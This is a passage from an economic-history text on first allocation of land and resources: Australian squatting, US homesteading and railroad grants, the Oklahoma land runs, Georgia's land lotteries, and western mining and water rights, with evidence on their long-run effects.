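How much harm a grant to large owners does seems to depend on what everyone else would have received. Landlord districts did worse than others in India but better than others in Peru. Indian cultivators outside the landlord areas had rights that the government recognised, whereas Peruvian villagers outside the hacienda areas were first subject to the mita and later had no enforceable title.

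### Squatters and selectors in Australia

In 1829 the governor of New South Wales limited settlement to 19 counties around Sydney. Good grassland lay beyond them, and many settlers drove their sheep onto it without permission instead of buying land inside the boundary. Colonial law treated this grassland as Crown land, although Aboriginal people lived on it and used it. The settlers, who became known as squatters, claimed very large areas before any law could stop them. Sadeghian points out that holdings could not have become so unequal within the official boundaries.

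Wool made the squatters rich, and Britain's textile mills came to depend on it. The colonial government began selling annual grazing licences in 1836. In 1847, about two decades after the illegal occupation began, the British government let squatters in the remoter districts take leases of up to 14 years, with the first right to buy parts of their land.

Alston, Harris and Mueller (2009), in *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights*, explain why this sequence is common on frontiers. While land is plentiful, neighbours can respect each other's claims without much help from a government. As more people arrive, the first claimants gain from organising to keep newcomers out, and later from asking the government for formal title. The risk of conflict rises if the government gives the legal right to somebody else and then fails to enforce it. The people already on the land have a "home court" advantage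 because they are richer, better connected and better placed to use force. Both sides then use up resources fighting over the land, which reduces what they gain from it.

By the 1860s, gold rushes had brought Australia many new voters who wanted farms. New South Wales passed a selection act in 1861 that allowed anyone to select between 40 and 320 acres of Crown land, including land that a squatter was leasing. The price was £1 an acre, with a quarter due at once, and the selector had to live on the land. Victoria passed similar laws.

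Squatters defended their land by paying other people, known as dummies, to select parts of it and hand them over. They also bought the waterholes and river frontages, which made the remaining dry land nearly worthless to anyone else. An official inquiry in New South Wales in 1883 found that these practices were widespread and that the law had largely failed to replace large holdings with small farms.

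The acts had some success. Selectors established many farms, especially where the land suited crops. Squatters who kept their best pasture now had to pay for it, often with borrowed money, so the state recovered some of what they had gained from their early claims even when the land did not change hands.

Sadeghian uses nineteenth-century maps to count how many squatters had settled in each region of New South Wales and Victoria. Regions that had more squatters have higher income inequality today, after allowing for soil, terrain, remoteness and average income. They also depend more on agriculture and have weaker public education. Sadeghian suggests that large landholders had little reason to support schools, because their farms needed unskilled workers.

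This is the weakest of the long-run comparisons. It has no boundary like that of the mita, so unmeasured differences between regions could explain the result. Counting squatters is also an odd way to measure concentration, since a region divided between two men would score lower than one with 20 smaller runs. The outcome is income inequality, which is related to the concentration of land ownership but not the same.

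The form of the original grants has affected how far the exclusion of Aboriginal people has eased. In the *Wik* case of 1996, Australia's High Court held that a pastoral lease did not necessarily extinguish native title, the rights to land that Aboriginal people hold under their own laws and customs. Native title can therefore survive on land that graziers only leased, although the graziers' rights prevail where the two conflict. A valid Crown grant of full ownership extinguished native title.

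## Homesteads, railroad grants and land runs in the United States

During the nineteenth century the United States government gained control of about 1.5 billion acres, and politicians argued for decades over how to transfer it to private owners. Alexander Hamilton's allies wanted to sell it in large tracts to raise money, while Thomas Jefferson's wanted small plots for independent farmers. Congress eventually did both, sometimes on adjacent square miles, so the American West allows a cleaner comparison of large and small allocations than most colonial grants do.

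The land came from Native nations. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) points out that every part of the continent was claimed by at least one nation as its sovereign territory, and that the early republic recognised this by making treaties. When a nation lost land to the United States, it lost both ownership of the land and the power to make laws there.

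### What the Homestead Act offered

Before 1862 the government mainly sold its land, usually for at least $1.25 an acre. A family that wanted 160 acres needed $200, and a rich buyer could buy as much as he could afford. Southern Democrats blocked proposals for free land, partly because small farms worked by their owners would have kept slavery out of the West. Congress passed the Homestead Act only after the South had seceded.

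The Homestead Act offered settlers 160 acres for $18 in fees if they lived on the land and cultivated it for five years. In *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, Mattheis and Raz (2021) estimate that 1.6 million people received about 10 percent of the land in the United States this way between 1862 and 1976.

According to the reference article *Homestead Acts*, any adult who had never taken up arms against the federal government could apply, which ruled out Confederate veterans. Immigrants qualified once they had applied for citizenship. Women could also claim land, but they had to be single or widowed, at least 21, and the head of a household, according to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *The Opening of Oklahoma*.

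The bigger obstacle for many people was getting through the five years. *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues, 2025) reports that settlers abandoned up to 45 percent of first claims. On the dry plains, 160 acres was often too little to live on. A ranch in some areas needed 2,560 acres, according to a government report from the 1870s cited in Broadstreet's *A Short Political-Economic History of Property Rights in the American West*. Congress raised the limit for poorer land to 320 acres in 1909 and 640 in 1916, which drew in more settlers who overgrazed the range and failed.

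Ranchers adapted by owning a homestead and grazing their cattle for free on the public land around it. In 1934 the Taylor Grazing Act closed 142 million acres to sale and grandfathered in existing ranchers, giving them grazing rights there based on their reported past use of the land. They had to pay a small fee per animal, but Broadstreet reports that the value of their farms rose by more than 40 percent in the following years.

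### What it costs to be first

Free land tempts people to settle before it is worth farming. Suppose a farm loses $100 in year 0, when there is no railway to carry the crop to market, and its net return rises by $10 a year as the region fills up. Interest is 10 percent, and each year's return arrives at the end of that year. The farm's annual return reaches zero in year 10, then is $10 in year 11, $20 in year 12 and so on.

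The farm is worth $1,000 to a settler who enters in year 10. Each year it in effect adds a new permanent income of $10 a year, which is worth $100 at an interest rate of 10 percent. At the same rate, gaining $100 every year is worth $1,000.

Someone with a secure right to the farm would wait until year 10 to settle it. But if the land goes to whoever settles first, a rival can arrive in year 9, when the farm is worth $900 even after subtracting a $10 loss in the first year. Another can arrive in year 8, when it is worth $800. Each earlier year lowers the value by another $100, and competition continues until someone settles in year 0, when the farm is worth nothing. The losses over the first ten years total $550, or $386 in year-0 money after allowing for interest. The $1,000 farm is also worth $386 in year-0 money, so the losses from settling early cancel its entire value.

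In *Property Rights in Space*, Friedman mentions the argument that homesteading wasted much of the value of American land in this way, and traces it to a 1983 paper by Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill. The example assumes evenly matched settlers. A family that could earn $20 a year more than anyone else from the same farm could beat the others by arriving just before year 0, and would keep about $200 of the value.

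### Settlement as a way to keep Native land

A land rush could be wasteful for settlers but useful to the government. *Why the Rush?* (2026), a book by Douglas Allen and Bryan Leonard, argues that homesteading established American control over contested land without military force. Settlers had to live on their claims, so they helped hold land that soldiers would otherwise have had to hold.

This explanation fits the early decades better than the later ones. About 63 percent of homesteads in the western states date from after 1895, when neither the Confederacy nor a foreign power threatened the West and there was little prospect of another Indian war. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, think the remaining threat came from the courts. By the 1870s the government was strong enough to ignore its treaties, and it took a great deal of land without agreement or payment. Tribes could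 sue to get it back, but once farms and towns covered the land, a tribe that won was likely to receive money instead.

Doubts about the government's title made land less valuable, and nobody would pay $1.25 an acre for land worth less than that. Homesteaders still came, partly because they paid almost nothing.

To test this, Allen and Leonard used an 1899 catalogue of land cessions to separate land that tribes had given up in something like a voluntary exchange from land the government had taken. Plots on taken land were 42 percent more likely to be late homesteads, rather than earlier homesteads or cash sales. Timing may explain some of this difference, since land taken in the 1880s was not available to homesteaders in the 1860s. Among claims made after 1895, where timing matters less, settlers on taken land were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have homesteaded their plots rather than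 bought them, compared with an average homesteading rate of 78 percent.

Low prices alone could produce this pattern, whatever officials intended. The allotment policy, which began with an act of 1887, provides better evidence of intent. The government divided reservations into individual farms for tribal members, declared the rest "surplus" and opened it to settlers. It had to sell the surplus because the law promised the tribes compensation, but it still required buyers to live on the land, as homesteaders did. The allotment acts took between 90 and 100 million acres out of the reservations, about two thirds of what the tribes had held.

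Some of these takings involved fraud. In the early 1890s, federal commissioners failed to get the agreement they wanted from the Kiowa and other tribes, and returned to Washington with an altered version carrying forged signatures. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1903.

Occupying land has mostly served to exclude its earlier users. In 1984 the Supreme Court acknowledged that an influx of settlers could shrink a reservation in practice, even without a clear law to that effect. But in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Court held that Congress had never dissolved the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, despite a century of settlement. The ruling concerned criminal jurisdiction, however, and did not return private land.

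### The Oklahoma run of 1889

The most famous race for land took place in the middle of Indian Territory, where the government had resettled tribes it had expelled from the East. The Creek and Seminole had ceded a district there in 1866, and the government had not assigned it to any other tribe. The district covered nearly 3,000 square miles (Chapman, 1957, *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma*). Ranchers grazed cattle on it almost without restriction. Would-be settlers from Kansas, known as Boomers, kept moving in illegally, and soldiers kept removing them.

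In March 1889 President Benjamin Harrison announced that the district would open at noon on April 22. According to the local history site Edmond History, his proclamation said that anyone who entered before then would have no legal right to land. Some people, known as "Sooners", went in early anyway, hid near the best land, and came out at noon as if they had just arrived. A railway already crossed the district, so many of them had been able to inspect it in advance.

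*What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush* describes riders planting stakes to mark their claims. As many as a third of the settlers came by train, and the trains had to go no faster than a horse so that passengers would have no advantage. The marker inscription in Historical Marker Database's *The Unassigned Lands* says more than 50,000 people rushed for about 2 million acres, enough for some 12,000 farms of 160 acres. The crowd was probably much smaller, since *How Many Rushed During the Oklahoma Land Openings* (2020) checks the traditional accounts against land grant records and censuses and concludes that they greatly exaggerate the numbers.

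A fixed starting time, if obeyed, prevents people from settling ten years too early, but they then compete on speed. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) studied more than 73,000 claims from five runs and a lottery. People raced faster where the land was better or racing cost less, so racing used up some of the land's value. It presumably still wasted less than ten years on a losing farm would have.

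For the 1901 opening, the government switched to a lottery, a method Georgia had used decades earlier. The interior secretary wanted to improve on "the old method of wild scramble", according to HistoryNet.

Land runs and lotteries did not turn Oklahoma into a society of independent farmers. By the 1910s, so many poor white farmers there were tenants or in debt that the state had the largest Socialist Party in the country. Native people had been dispossessed of much of their land, but Phillips (2026), in *Indian Landlords and Socialist Votes*, notes that these farmers also encountered a great deal of land that Native people still owned.

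### Railroad squares beside homestead squares

Congress wanted railways in places with few taxpayers, so it paid the companies partly in land. Surveyors had already divided the West into numbered squares, each a mile across. The company received the odd-numbered squares within a set distance of the track (20 miles for the Union Pacific line in Nebraska), and the government kept the even-numbered ones, which formed a checkerboard pattern. Railroads eventually received about 170 million acres, or 9 percent of the continental United States.

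The railroad companies had construction loans to repay and sold to anyone, in any quantity. On the government's squares, the Homestead Act generally limited a settler to 160 acres. Neighbouring squares with the same soil and equally close to the railway could therefore start out with very different owners.

Smith (2026) uses this as a natural experiment in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*. Land where ownership was more concentrated at the start is worth 4.5 percent less today and has 23 percent less fixed capital, such as buildings and irrigation works.

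*Land Concentration and Long-Run Development*, an earlier draft by Smith (2020), reports that in one Nebraska county the first properties on railroad squares were typically 3.7 times as large as those on adjacent squares. In another, tax assessors in 1912 valued buildings and other improvements 77 percent lower on the railroad squares. In parts of Kansas and Nebraska, these squares still had about 25 percent fewer farmhouses in 1940. Smith found no significant differences between odd and even squares outside the grant areas, where the government had owned both, so the numbering or the soil is unlikely to explain the gaps.

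Large owners usually could not work all their land themselves, and many lived elsewhere, so they often let it to sharecroppers, who paid with part of the harvest. In Smith's model, the tenant keeps half the crop and therefore puts in half the effort an owner would. The landlord also gains less from improvements. A new ditch worth $100 to a farmer who owns the land is worth only $50 to a landlord with a tenant, so if it costs $70, only the farmer would dig it.

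In the model, the landlord sells to the farmer at once if sales cost nothing to arrange, as the Coase theorem predicts. If arranging sales is costly, some land stays with landlords and goes unimproved, which makes it less attractive to farmers who might have bought it later. Sales sometimes made the problem worse, because landlords bought nearby settlers' farms.

The details mostly fit this explanation. The loss of value appears mainly where sharecropping was common relative to other kinds of tenancy, and there is little or no loss on the poorest soils, which suit grazing and need few improvements. Smith finds little sign that large owners captured local politics, which is how Engerman and Sokoloff

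 explained outcomes in Latin America. Owners of railroad squares paid their taxes more promptly than their neighbours and were slightly less likely to run for office. But neighbouring squares share a county government, so the comparison of land values would not show any harm that large owners did to the whole county.

The 4.5 percent probably also understates the grants' full effect. In the draft, Smith compares government land on either side of the grants' outer edge. Land just inside, with railroad squares for neighbours, has 14 percent less investment and is worth 11 percent less than land just outside. The grants therefore affected the homestead squares in the checkerboard too, so using those squares as the baseline leaves out part of the damage.

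Modern effects are 23 to 64 percent of their historical size, depending on the measure. In Maryland Today's *UMD Economist Finds Land Policy Stretching Back to the American Frontier Shapes*, Smith said the results "push back on the idea that markets naturally fix early imbalances". The results do show that the imbalances were not completely fixed, but between 36 and 77 percent of the original effect has disappeared without any land reform.

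Today, railroad squares differ from the others mostly in how people use the land. Their owners live only about 4 percent farther from their property than owners of the other squares, so little of the absentee pattern is left.

Congress could have avoided much of the loss and still paid for the railroads. Smith estimates in the draft that the best possible division would have raised the 2017 value of the land in the sample by $28 billion, or 4.8 percent. Congress could have achieved most of that gain by giving the companies more of the rugged land and keeping the good farmland for homesteaders.

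### Why homesteaded areas can also be poorer

Mattheis and Raz find that places with many homesteads are poorer and more rural today, which is surprising if homesteads did better than railroad land.

Their main evidence comes from southern Kansas. Between 1865 and 1870 the Osage ceded land there on condition that the government sell it for their benefit, so nobody could homestead it. Settlers inside the old Osage boundary paid for their farms and received title at once, while those outside could get land free after living on it and farming it for five years. The plots were the same size on both sides, only actual settlers could buy, and the boundary was an arbitrary straight line.

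In 1990, house values and rents were about half a standard deviation lower just outside the boundary, in the homestead area, than just inside it. (A standard deviation measures how widely places typically differ from the average.) Farther east, where settlers on both sides had bought their land before the Act, the boundary makes no difference. Mattheis and Raz got a similar result when they compared counties across a wider area, using how much land was privately owned by 1862.

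The five-year residency condition probably attracted people who were unusually good at farming, or had few other prospects, and kept them on the land. This did little harm while almost everyone farmed, and the differences in occupation between the two sides had faded by 1900. After 1910, as the region moved into manufacturing and services, the homestead side was slower to change. Businesses and new migrants preferred the other side, and by 1940 wages on the homestead side were 0.35 standard deviations lower than on the other side.

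This gap almost closed and then widened, so a measurement taken in 1900 would have suggested that the terms of settlement no longer mattered.

The two studies are compatible because Smith compares homesteads with larger properties that often had tenants, while Mattheis and Raz compare them with farms of the same size that settlers had bought. Small farms can be better than large tenanted ones even if buying a small farm is better than earning it through five years of compulsory farming. The results could also differ because neighbouring squares on the checkerboard use the same towns. If homesteading held a town back, both squares would suffer, and Smith's comparison would not show the harm.

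Together, the results suggest that selling small farms outright might have worked best, though the evidence comes from different places. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* is consistent with this. It finds that homesteading had a negative effect on modern land use compared with cash sales, and suggests that early homesteaders were "in the way" of later development.

The Kansas evidence has limits. Price and conditions both changed at the Osage boundary, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the five-year rule from the effect of charging money, which may have selected richer settlers. People and firms could also move a few miles across the line, making one side poorer and the other richer without much overall loss. The boundary can serve as a natural experiment only because the Osage gave up the land on both sides of it. Carlos and colleagues list an earlier version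 of the study among those that use Native land only as a statistical device or leave Native people out entirely.

### Oil under some of the farms

None of these studies followed the settlers' families. Later oil discoveries in western Oklahoma made that possible. Homesteaders had claimed their plots there from 1889 onwards without knowing that some lay above oil. Companies began finding it in the 1910s and typically paid the landowner an eighth of the value of production, so a farmer could become rich while the neighbours got nothing.

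Ellsworth and colleagues compare homesteaders within the same six-by-six-mile area. They count a family as having oil if its 160 acres had at least four wells by 1940, because one or two wells may have been dry. The median windfall was about $14,000 in 1940, or 28 years of a manual labourer's earnings.

The parents often stopped working and moved to town. Children who were under 18 when oil was found nearby got 1.1 more years of schooling than their neighbours' children, who averaged about ten. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to finish high school. Sons went into occupations where typical incomes were 14 percent higher. Daughters were 11 percentage points less likely to have married by 1940, probably because they married later.

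It is less clear that the children became wealthier. Neither their own wages nor their home ownership shows a significant increase. The sample is small, with 1,443 children, 201 of them from families with oil. The children were 18 to 40 when the 1940 census recorded them, so some may not yet have inherited anything.

The results have also changed a lot between drafts. An earlier version, *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues, 2023), used a much larger sample but a cruder measure of who had oil. It found no effect on schooling and a small rise in home ownership, almost the reverse of the present findings. The newer version measures who had oil more precisely, so its schooling result is more credible, but I would not be surprised if another revision changed it again.

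Winning land in Georgia's 1832 lottery had no detectable effect on the wealth or literacy of the winners' sons. The windfall was worth about five years of a labourer's wages, less than a fifth of the median oil windfall. This difference in size may explain the different results, but so may the form of the wealth. A Georgia winner who kept the land had to farm it and might have needed his children's help, while oil royalties arrived whether or not anyone in the family worked.

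The wording of the original grant determined who received those royalties. These Oklahoma homesteaders owned the minerals beneath their farms, but under several later homestead laws, including a 1916 law that offered 640 acres, the government kept the minerals.

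## Georgia's land lotteries

Georgia began allocating land by lottery almost a century before the Oklahoma lottery of 1901, and on a much larger scale. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Land Lottery System*, eight lotteries between 1805 and 1833 transferred about three quarters of the state to roughly 100,000 families and individuals, typically for a few cents an acre. Bleakley and Ferrie have studied what happened afterwards to both the winners' families and the land, which allows an unusually direct comparison of how long the lotteries affected each.

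### Why Georgia chose a lottery

Georgia turned to lotteries after two scandals in the 1790s. In the Pine Barrens fraud, speculators packed local land commissions with allies and resold claims, including claims to land that did not exist. In 1795 the legislature sold 35 million acres in present-day Alabama and Mississippi to four companies for $500,000, or about 1.4 cents an acre. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Yazoo Land Fraud*, a US senator had arranged gifts of money and land for legislators, officials and newspaper editors.

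Opponents won control of the legislature and cancelled the corrupt sale in 1796, about a year after it was made. But northern speculators had already bought land from the companies, and in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the US Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was unconstitutional. In 1814 Congress provided $5 million to compensate the claimants, ten times what the companies had paid.

A lottery was much harder to corrupt. Surveyors divided the land into lots before the draw, so someone who bribed them to mark out an especially good lot could not be sure of winning it.

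### The 1832 draw

The land for the 1832 lottery belonged to the Cherokee, who were still living there and fighting eviction in court. They farmed about 19,000 acres of it, and their corn production compared well with that of nearby white farmers. Georgia Archives' *Case Studies* dates the treaty for this land to December 1835, three years after the draw. The Cherokee were expelled in 1838 in the forced march called the Trail of Tears.

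Georgia Archives' *1832 Land Lottery* lists who could enter. A single man of 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years got one draw, and a married man got two. Widows, orphans and some veterans also qualified. Enslaved people, free people of colour and Native Americans were excluded. The rules also barred anyone who had already moved into Cherokee territory or mined there since June 1830, so arriving early was a disadvantage, unlike in Australia. About 98 percent of eligible men registered.

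Officials put about 85,000 slips with names on them into one drum. They filled a second drum with 18,309 slips, each describing a 160-acre lot, and more than 66,000 blanks, enough to match the number of names. They then drew slips in pairs, one from each drum. A person whose name was drawn with a lot won that lot, and everyone else won nothing. The blanks also made it harder for anyone to improve his odds by keeping other names out of the drum.

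Winners paid $18 to register their title. They did not have to live on the land or even see it, and could sell it at once, as winners of mobile-phone licences could in the 1980s. According to the preface to an 1838 list of winners, reproduced in AccessGenealogy's *The Cherokee Land Lottery*, surveyors were known to misjudge the quality of lots, and few people bought land without inspecting it. The state sold unclaimed lots to the highest bidder, according to Georgia Archives' *Land Lottery Records*.

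### What happened to the winners' families

No statewide list of entrants survives, so Bleakley and Ferrie reconstructed one. They searched the 1850 census for white men with a child born in Georgia in the three years before the lottery and none born elsewhere in those years, which suggested that the men met the residence rule. They found 14,306 such men and matched 1,758 of them by name to exactly one person on the list of winners. The winners and losers were similar in age, birthplace and literacy, as expected if the draw was fair and the matching worked.

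Eighteen years after the draw, the winners were about $748 richer (the midpoint of estimates from $572 to $923), or roughly five years of unskilled pay. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the average lot was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850, so the winners as a group seem to have kept their gain.

Winners did not spend their winnings on more schooling for their children. Among both winners and losers, 34 percent of children aged 5 to 17 had attended school in the previous year. Winners' sons did no better than losers' sons in wealth, as recorded in the 1870 census, or in literacy and occupation, as recorded in the 1880 census. Winners' grandchildren were no more literate than losers' grandchildren and were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to be in school.

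Among the men in the study, fathers with 10 percent more wealth in 1850 tended to have sons with roughly 1 to 3 percent more in 1870. But lottery winnings did not affect sons as this pattern would predict. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that children of rich parents did well mainly because of family characteristics other than wealth.

The finding on sons' wealth does not rule out a small inheritance. If a winner had divided his gain equally among his children, each would have received only about $140, and the margin of error in the 1870 data is wide enough to include an effect of that size. Bleakley and Ferrie can confidently rule out an inheritance only if they assume that each share would have grown by more than about 3 percent a year.

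### Which winners ended up richer

The average gain of $748 was very unevenly spread. In their companion paper on the distribution of wealth, Bleakley and Ferrie find that the poorest third of winners were about as poor in 1850 as the poorest third of losers. The median winner had $1,000 and the median loser had $800. At the 75th percentile, winners had $3,550 and losers had $3,000. The Gini coefficient was higher among winners, even though every winner had received a lot of the same size at random.

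The comparison shows how many winners were poor in 1850, but not which winners would have been poor without the lottery. Some may have moved up while others fell, so the comparison does not prove that every man who would otherwise have been poor lost his winnings.

Unclaimed prizes cannot explain the pattern, because winners at every level of wealth had claimed about half of their lots by 1838. Bad luck alone cannot explain it either. To wipe out the gains of 95 percent of poor winners in 18 years, bad luck would have to strike about 15 percent of them each year, or 80 percent in a decade. Yet fewer than 30 percent of even the poorest men in 1850 had $100 or less in 1860. Bleakley and Ferrie suspect that some men were better able to hold on to wealth, perhaps because they were more skilled or patient, but they have no direct measure of skill or patience.

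Across the state, the lotteries may still have made landownership less concentrated. The New Georgia Encyclopedia reports that Georgia's planters held less land on average than planters in other southern states, and credits the lotteries with breaking the old coastal elite's control. It also notes that the lotteries helped more white Georgians become slaveholders.

### Why the surveyors' grid lasted longer

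All the lots in a lottery area were the same size, but sizes ranged from 40 to 490 acres between areas. Surveyors marked out 490-acre lots in the southeast because much of it was swamp, then used the same size on better land farther west. On one page of Lowndes County tax records from 1830, ten years after the county's lottery, 16 of the 20 local farms were exactly 490 acres or a multiple or even fraction of that.

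To measure how long this lasted, Bleakley and Ferrie compare farm sizes in the lottery areas with those in neighbouring areas that had similar land but no lottery. Where the original lots were 100 acres larger, farms were still about 100 acres larger in 1880. The difference had fallen to about 50 acres by 1900. It was about 10 acres in 1930, according to a separate comparison within the lottery areas, and had disappeared by the middle of the century.

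Farms of the wrong size were less valuable. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the grid reduced land values by about 20 percent in the late nineteenth century but by only a few percent by 1920. The 20 percent figure comes from a preliminary 2014 draft and assumes that farms in the neighbouring areas were close to the best size. Other versions of the calculation for 1880 give losses of 11 to 16 percent.

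The Coase theorem suggests that owners should have traded land until their farms were the right size, but they often could not make small adjustments. Suppose two neighbours each have 10 acres too few. Being 10 acres short costs a farmer $100 and being 20 acres short costs $400, because the loss grows with the square of the shortage. If one sells 10 acres to the other, the buyer gains $100 but the seller loses $300, so they cannot agree on a price.

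Several farmers would do better by buying a whole farm together and dividing it. But its owner could hold out for most of the gain, and some owners had moved west and could not be found.

Rectangular lots were probably not the main problem. Alabama and Florida also used a rectangular survey, but the federal government sold land there gradually. Twenty years after the nearest lottery, buyers near the Georgia border had taken at most two fifths of the land they would eventually buy, so a farmer who wanted to expand could often buy an unclaimed lot next door. Georgia had assigned almost every lot at the start.

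The grid outlasted the winners' advantage partly because changing it required neighbours to agree, whereas a family could spend its winnings or divide them among its children without asking anyone else. The grid also lasted whether or not the winners stayed. In four counties that Georgia opened by lottery in the 1820s, only about 12 percent of landowners had won the land they occupied.

Land trading between owners may explain only part of the long decline in the grid's effect. The census counted each tenant's plot as a separate farm, so when a landlord divided a plantation among sharecroppers, average farm size fell without any change in ownership. Comparing Georgia with its neighbours removes this problem only if tenancy spread in the same way in both.

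### How far the family results apply

The prizes were modest, so the result may not hold for large fortunes. Oklahoma's oil windfalls, for example, did bring children more schooling. *Slaveholder ancestry and current net worth* finds that members of Congress whose ancestors held 16 or more enslaved people are about five times as rich as members whose ancestors held none. This is only a correlation, so it cannot separate the effect of inherited money from that of everything else these families passed on.

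Regular payments may also affect children differently from a single windfall. Since 1996 a casino in North Carolina has paid members of a Native American tribe an average of about $5,000 a year. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* cites evidence that the payments brought lasting benefits to children.

Errors in matching names could have hidden some of the lottery's effect. To check, Bleakley and Ferrie looked for the winners' names among men whose children were born in South Carolina, who should not have been eligible. They found matches about a quarter as often as in the Georgia sample. If coincidental matches were equally common in Georgia, roughly one in four apparent winners was a namesake.

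Bleakley and Ferrie may also have counted some winners as losers. If there were 85,000 slips, a father with two draws had about a 38 percent chance of winning at least one lot, but they identify only 12 to 16 percent of the men as winners. Surviving lists from two counties show winning rates close to 16 percent, so the 85,000 may be the number of people instead of slips. Both kinds of error would make winners and losers look more alike than they were. But the errors cannot have hidden every difference, since the fathers' gain of several hundred dollars shows up in the same matches.

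The sons were harder to trace than their fathers. Bleakley and Ferrie found 37 percent of the sons in 1870 and 46 percent in 1880. They did not try to follow daughters, most of whom would have changed their surnames when they married.

The Civil War is a more serious difficulty for the findings on wealth. More than half of the winners' extra wealth in 1850 was in enslaved people, and emancipation freed them without compensating the owners. Bleakley and Ferrie therefore checked the sons' wealth in 1860, before the war, and again found no advantage. But the sons they traced were all under 30 in 1860, and many of their fathers were probably still alive, so their wealth that year is weak evidence of what they would have inherited without the war. The findings on schooling in 1850 do not have this problem.

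The comparison also covers only white men and their descendants. A white Georgian who lost the draw could still buy a lot from a winner, and he may have gained in other ways as settlers took over the Cherokee land. The comparison would miss any advantage that winners and losers shared over the people Georgia had excluded. The finding that winning made no detectable difference to a man's grandchildren therefore cannot show how long the Cherokee families' loss lasted.

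## Mining claims and water rights in the American West

Georgia barred anyone who had recently mined on Cherokee land from entering its 1832 lottery. In California 16 years later, the people who arrived early wrote the rules themselves. A carpenter found gold there in January 1848, nine days before Mexico ceded the territory to the United States. Most of the goldfield became federal land, but Congress had passed no law for selling or leasing it. The tens of thousands who came to dig were trespassers. The army had too few soldiers to remove them, and many of those soldiers deserted to dig as well.

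The miners took this ground from Native Californians, whose population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between the mid-1840s and 1870. Settlers killed many of them, and more died of disease and hunger.

### What the camps let a miner keep

Miners formed hundreds of districts, often covering a single gulch or stretch of creek. A public meeting adopted a short code and elected someone to record claims. A typical code let each man stake one claim, and the finder of a new deposit often got a second as a reward. A claim might be only 10 or 15 feet square on very rich ground, or run 100 feet along the creek on poorer ground. The miner marked his claim with stakes or by leaving his tools there.

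A miner had to keep working his claim to hold it. Some mining codes required one day's work in every three while there was water to wash the gravel, and anyone could take over a claim whose holder fell short. The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright argue that the codes dealt as much with the rights of people taking over claims as with the rights of people holding them.

Claims went to whoever took possession first, but nobody could keep much more than he could dig. Many camps excluded Chinese and Mexican miners, and in 1850 California began charging foreign miners $20 a month.

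### The Mining Law of 1872

After the Civil War, some members of Congress wanted to sell the mines to pay off the national debt. Western senators resisted, and an 1866 act instead opened federal mineral land to everyone, subject to the miners' own local rules. The Mining Law of 1872 made this a permanent national system.

Under the 1872 law, someone who finds a valuable deposit on open federal land can claim about 20 acres. The claimant originally had to do $100 worth of work on the claim each year, about a month's wages for a miner. He could also buy the land outright, for $5 an acre if the mineral was in solid rock and $2.50 if it was in loose gravel. He owed the government no royalty on what he mined. Congress kept the mining camps' work requirement but set no limit on the number of claims one person could stake, which benefited mining companies.

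In 1920 Congress moved oil, gas and coal to a leasing system, under which companies pay the government a share of the value of what they extract. For new onshore oil and gas leases, that share is at least an eighth. Gold, silver, copper, lithium and other hardrock minerals remain under the 1872 mining law, and miners still pay no federal royalty on them.

The purchase price also stayed the same for more than a century. In 1994 a court order forced the interior secretary, Bruce Babbitt, to sell nearly 2,000 acres in Nevada to a subsidiary of a Canadian company for less than $10,000. The land held an estimated $10 billion in gold. Later that year Congress stopped accepting new applications to buy claims, but it did this through a spending bill, so it has had to renew the ban every year. Most claimants now pay an annual fee, recently $200 a claim, instead of doing the $100 of work.

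The House of Representatives passed bills to impose a mining royalty in 1993 and 2007, but neither became law. The 2007 bill would have charged new mines 8 percent and existing mines 4 percent, so even the reformers proposed better terms for incumbents. Mining companies argue that a royalty would close marginal mines and that they invested on the existing terms, though the second argument is weaker for mines that have not yet opened.

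A claim holder who has not bought the land can still lose the claim. The Locke family of Nevada ran a gravel business on ten claims and filed their annual paperwork on December 31, 1980, but the law required filing "prior to December 31". In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could extinguish claims for missing such a deadline, even by a day.

### How first possession came to govern water

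Miners needed water to wash their gravel, and often brought it several miles by ditch. They applied the same first-come rule to the water as to the ground. In *Irwin v. Phillips* (1855), California's Supreme Court sided with a canal owner who had diverted a stream before other miners settled on its banks.

This departed sharply from the eastern states' riparian system, in which the right to use a stream belongs to the owners of the land beside it. Leonard and Libecap (2016), in *Collective Action by Contract*, explain that each owner may make "reasonable use" of the water, without a fixed quantity. Owners cannot sell the water separately from the land, and in a drought they must all cut back in proportion.

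The western rule for water is prior appropriation. A user establishes a right by diverting water from a stream and putting it to beneficial use, such as irrigating crops or supplying a town. The water can be used miles from the stream. The right covers a stated amount and has a priority date, usually the date the user began diverting the water. In a shortage, the holder of the oldest right takes the full amount before the next holder takes any. In many states, a user who leaves the water in the stream for five years can lose the right.

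Suppose three users hold rights to a stream that carries 150 units in a normal year. That is enough to supply all three in full, so the dates of their claims make no difference. In a dry year the flow falls to 80 units.

| Priority date | Size of right | Supply under priority | Supply under proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 50 | 50 | about 27 |
| 1900 | 40 | 30 | about 21 |
| 1950 | 60 | 0 | 32 |

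Under the priority rule, the two later users bear the whole shortage. Proportional sharing gives the most water to the 1950 user, who has the largest right. If dry years become more common, the 1870 priority date becomes more valuable even though its owner has done nothing new.

The 1950 user need not go without water, because holders can sell or lease their water rights. If the 1950 user is a city that would pay $500 for a unit of water, and the 1870 user is a hay farmer who earns $50 from it, both gain when the farmer leases it to the city for $200. As the Coase theorem predicts, the water goes to the more valuable use, and the early claimant receives the payment.

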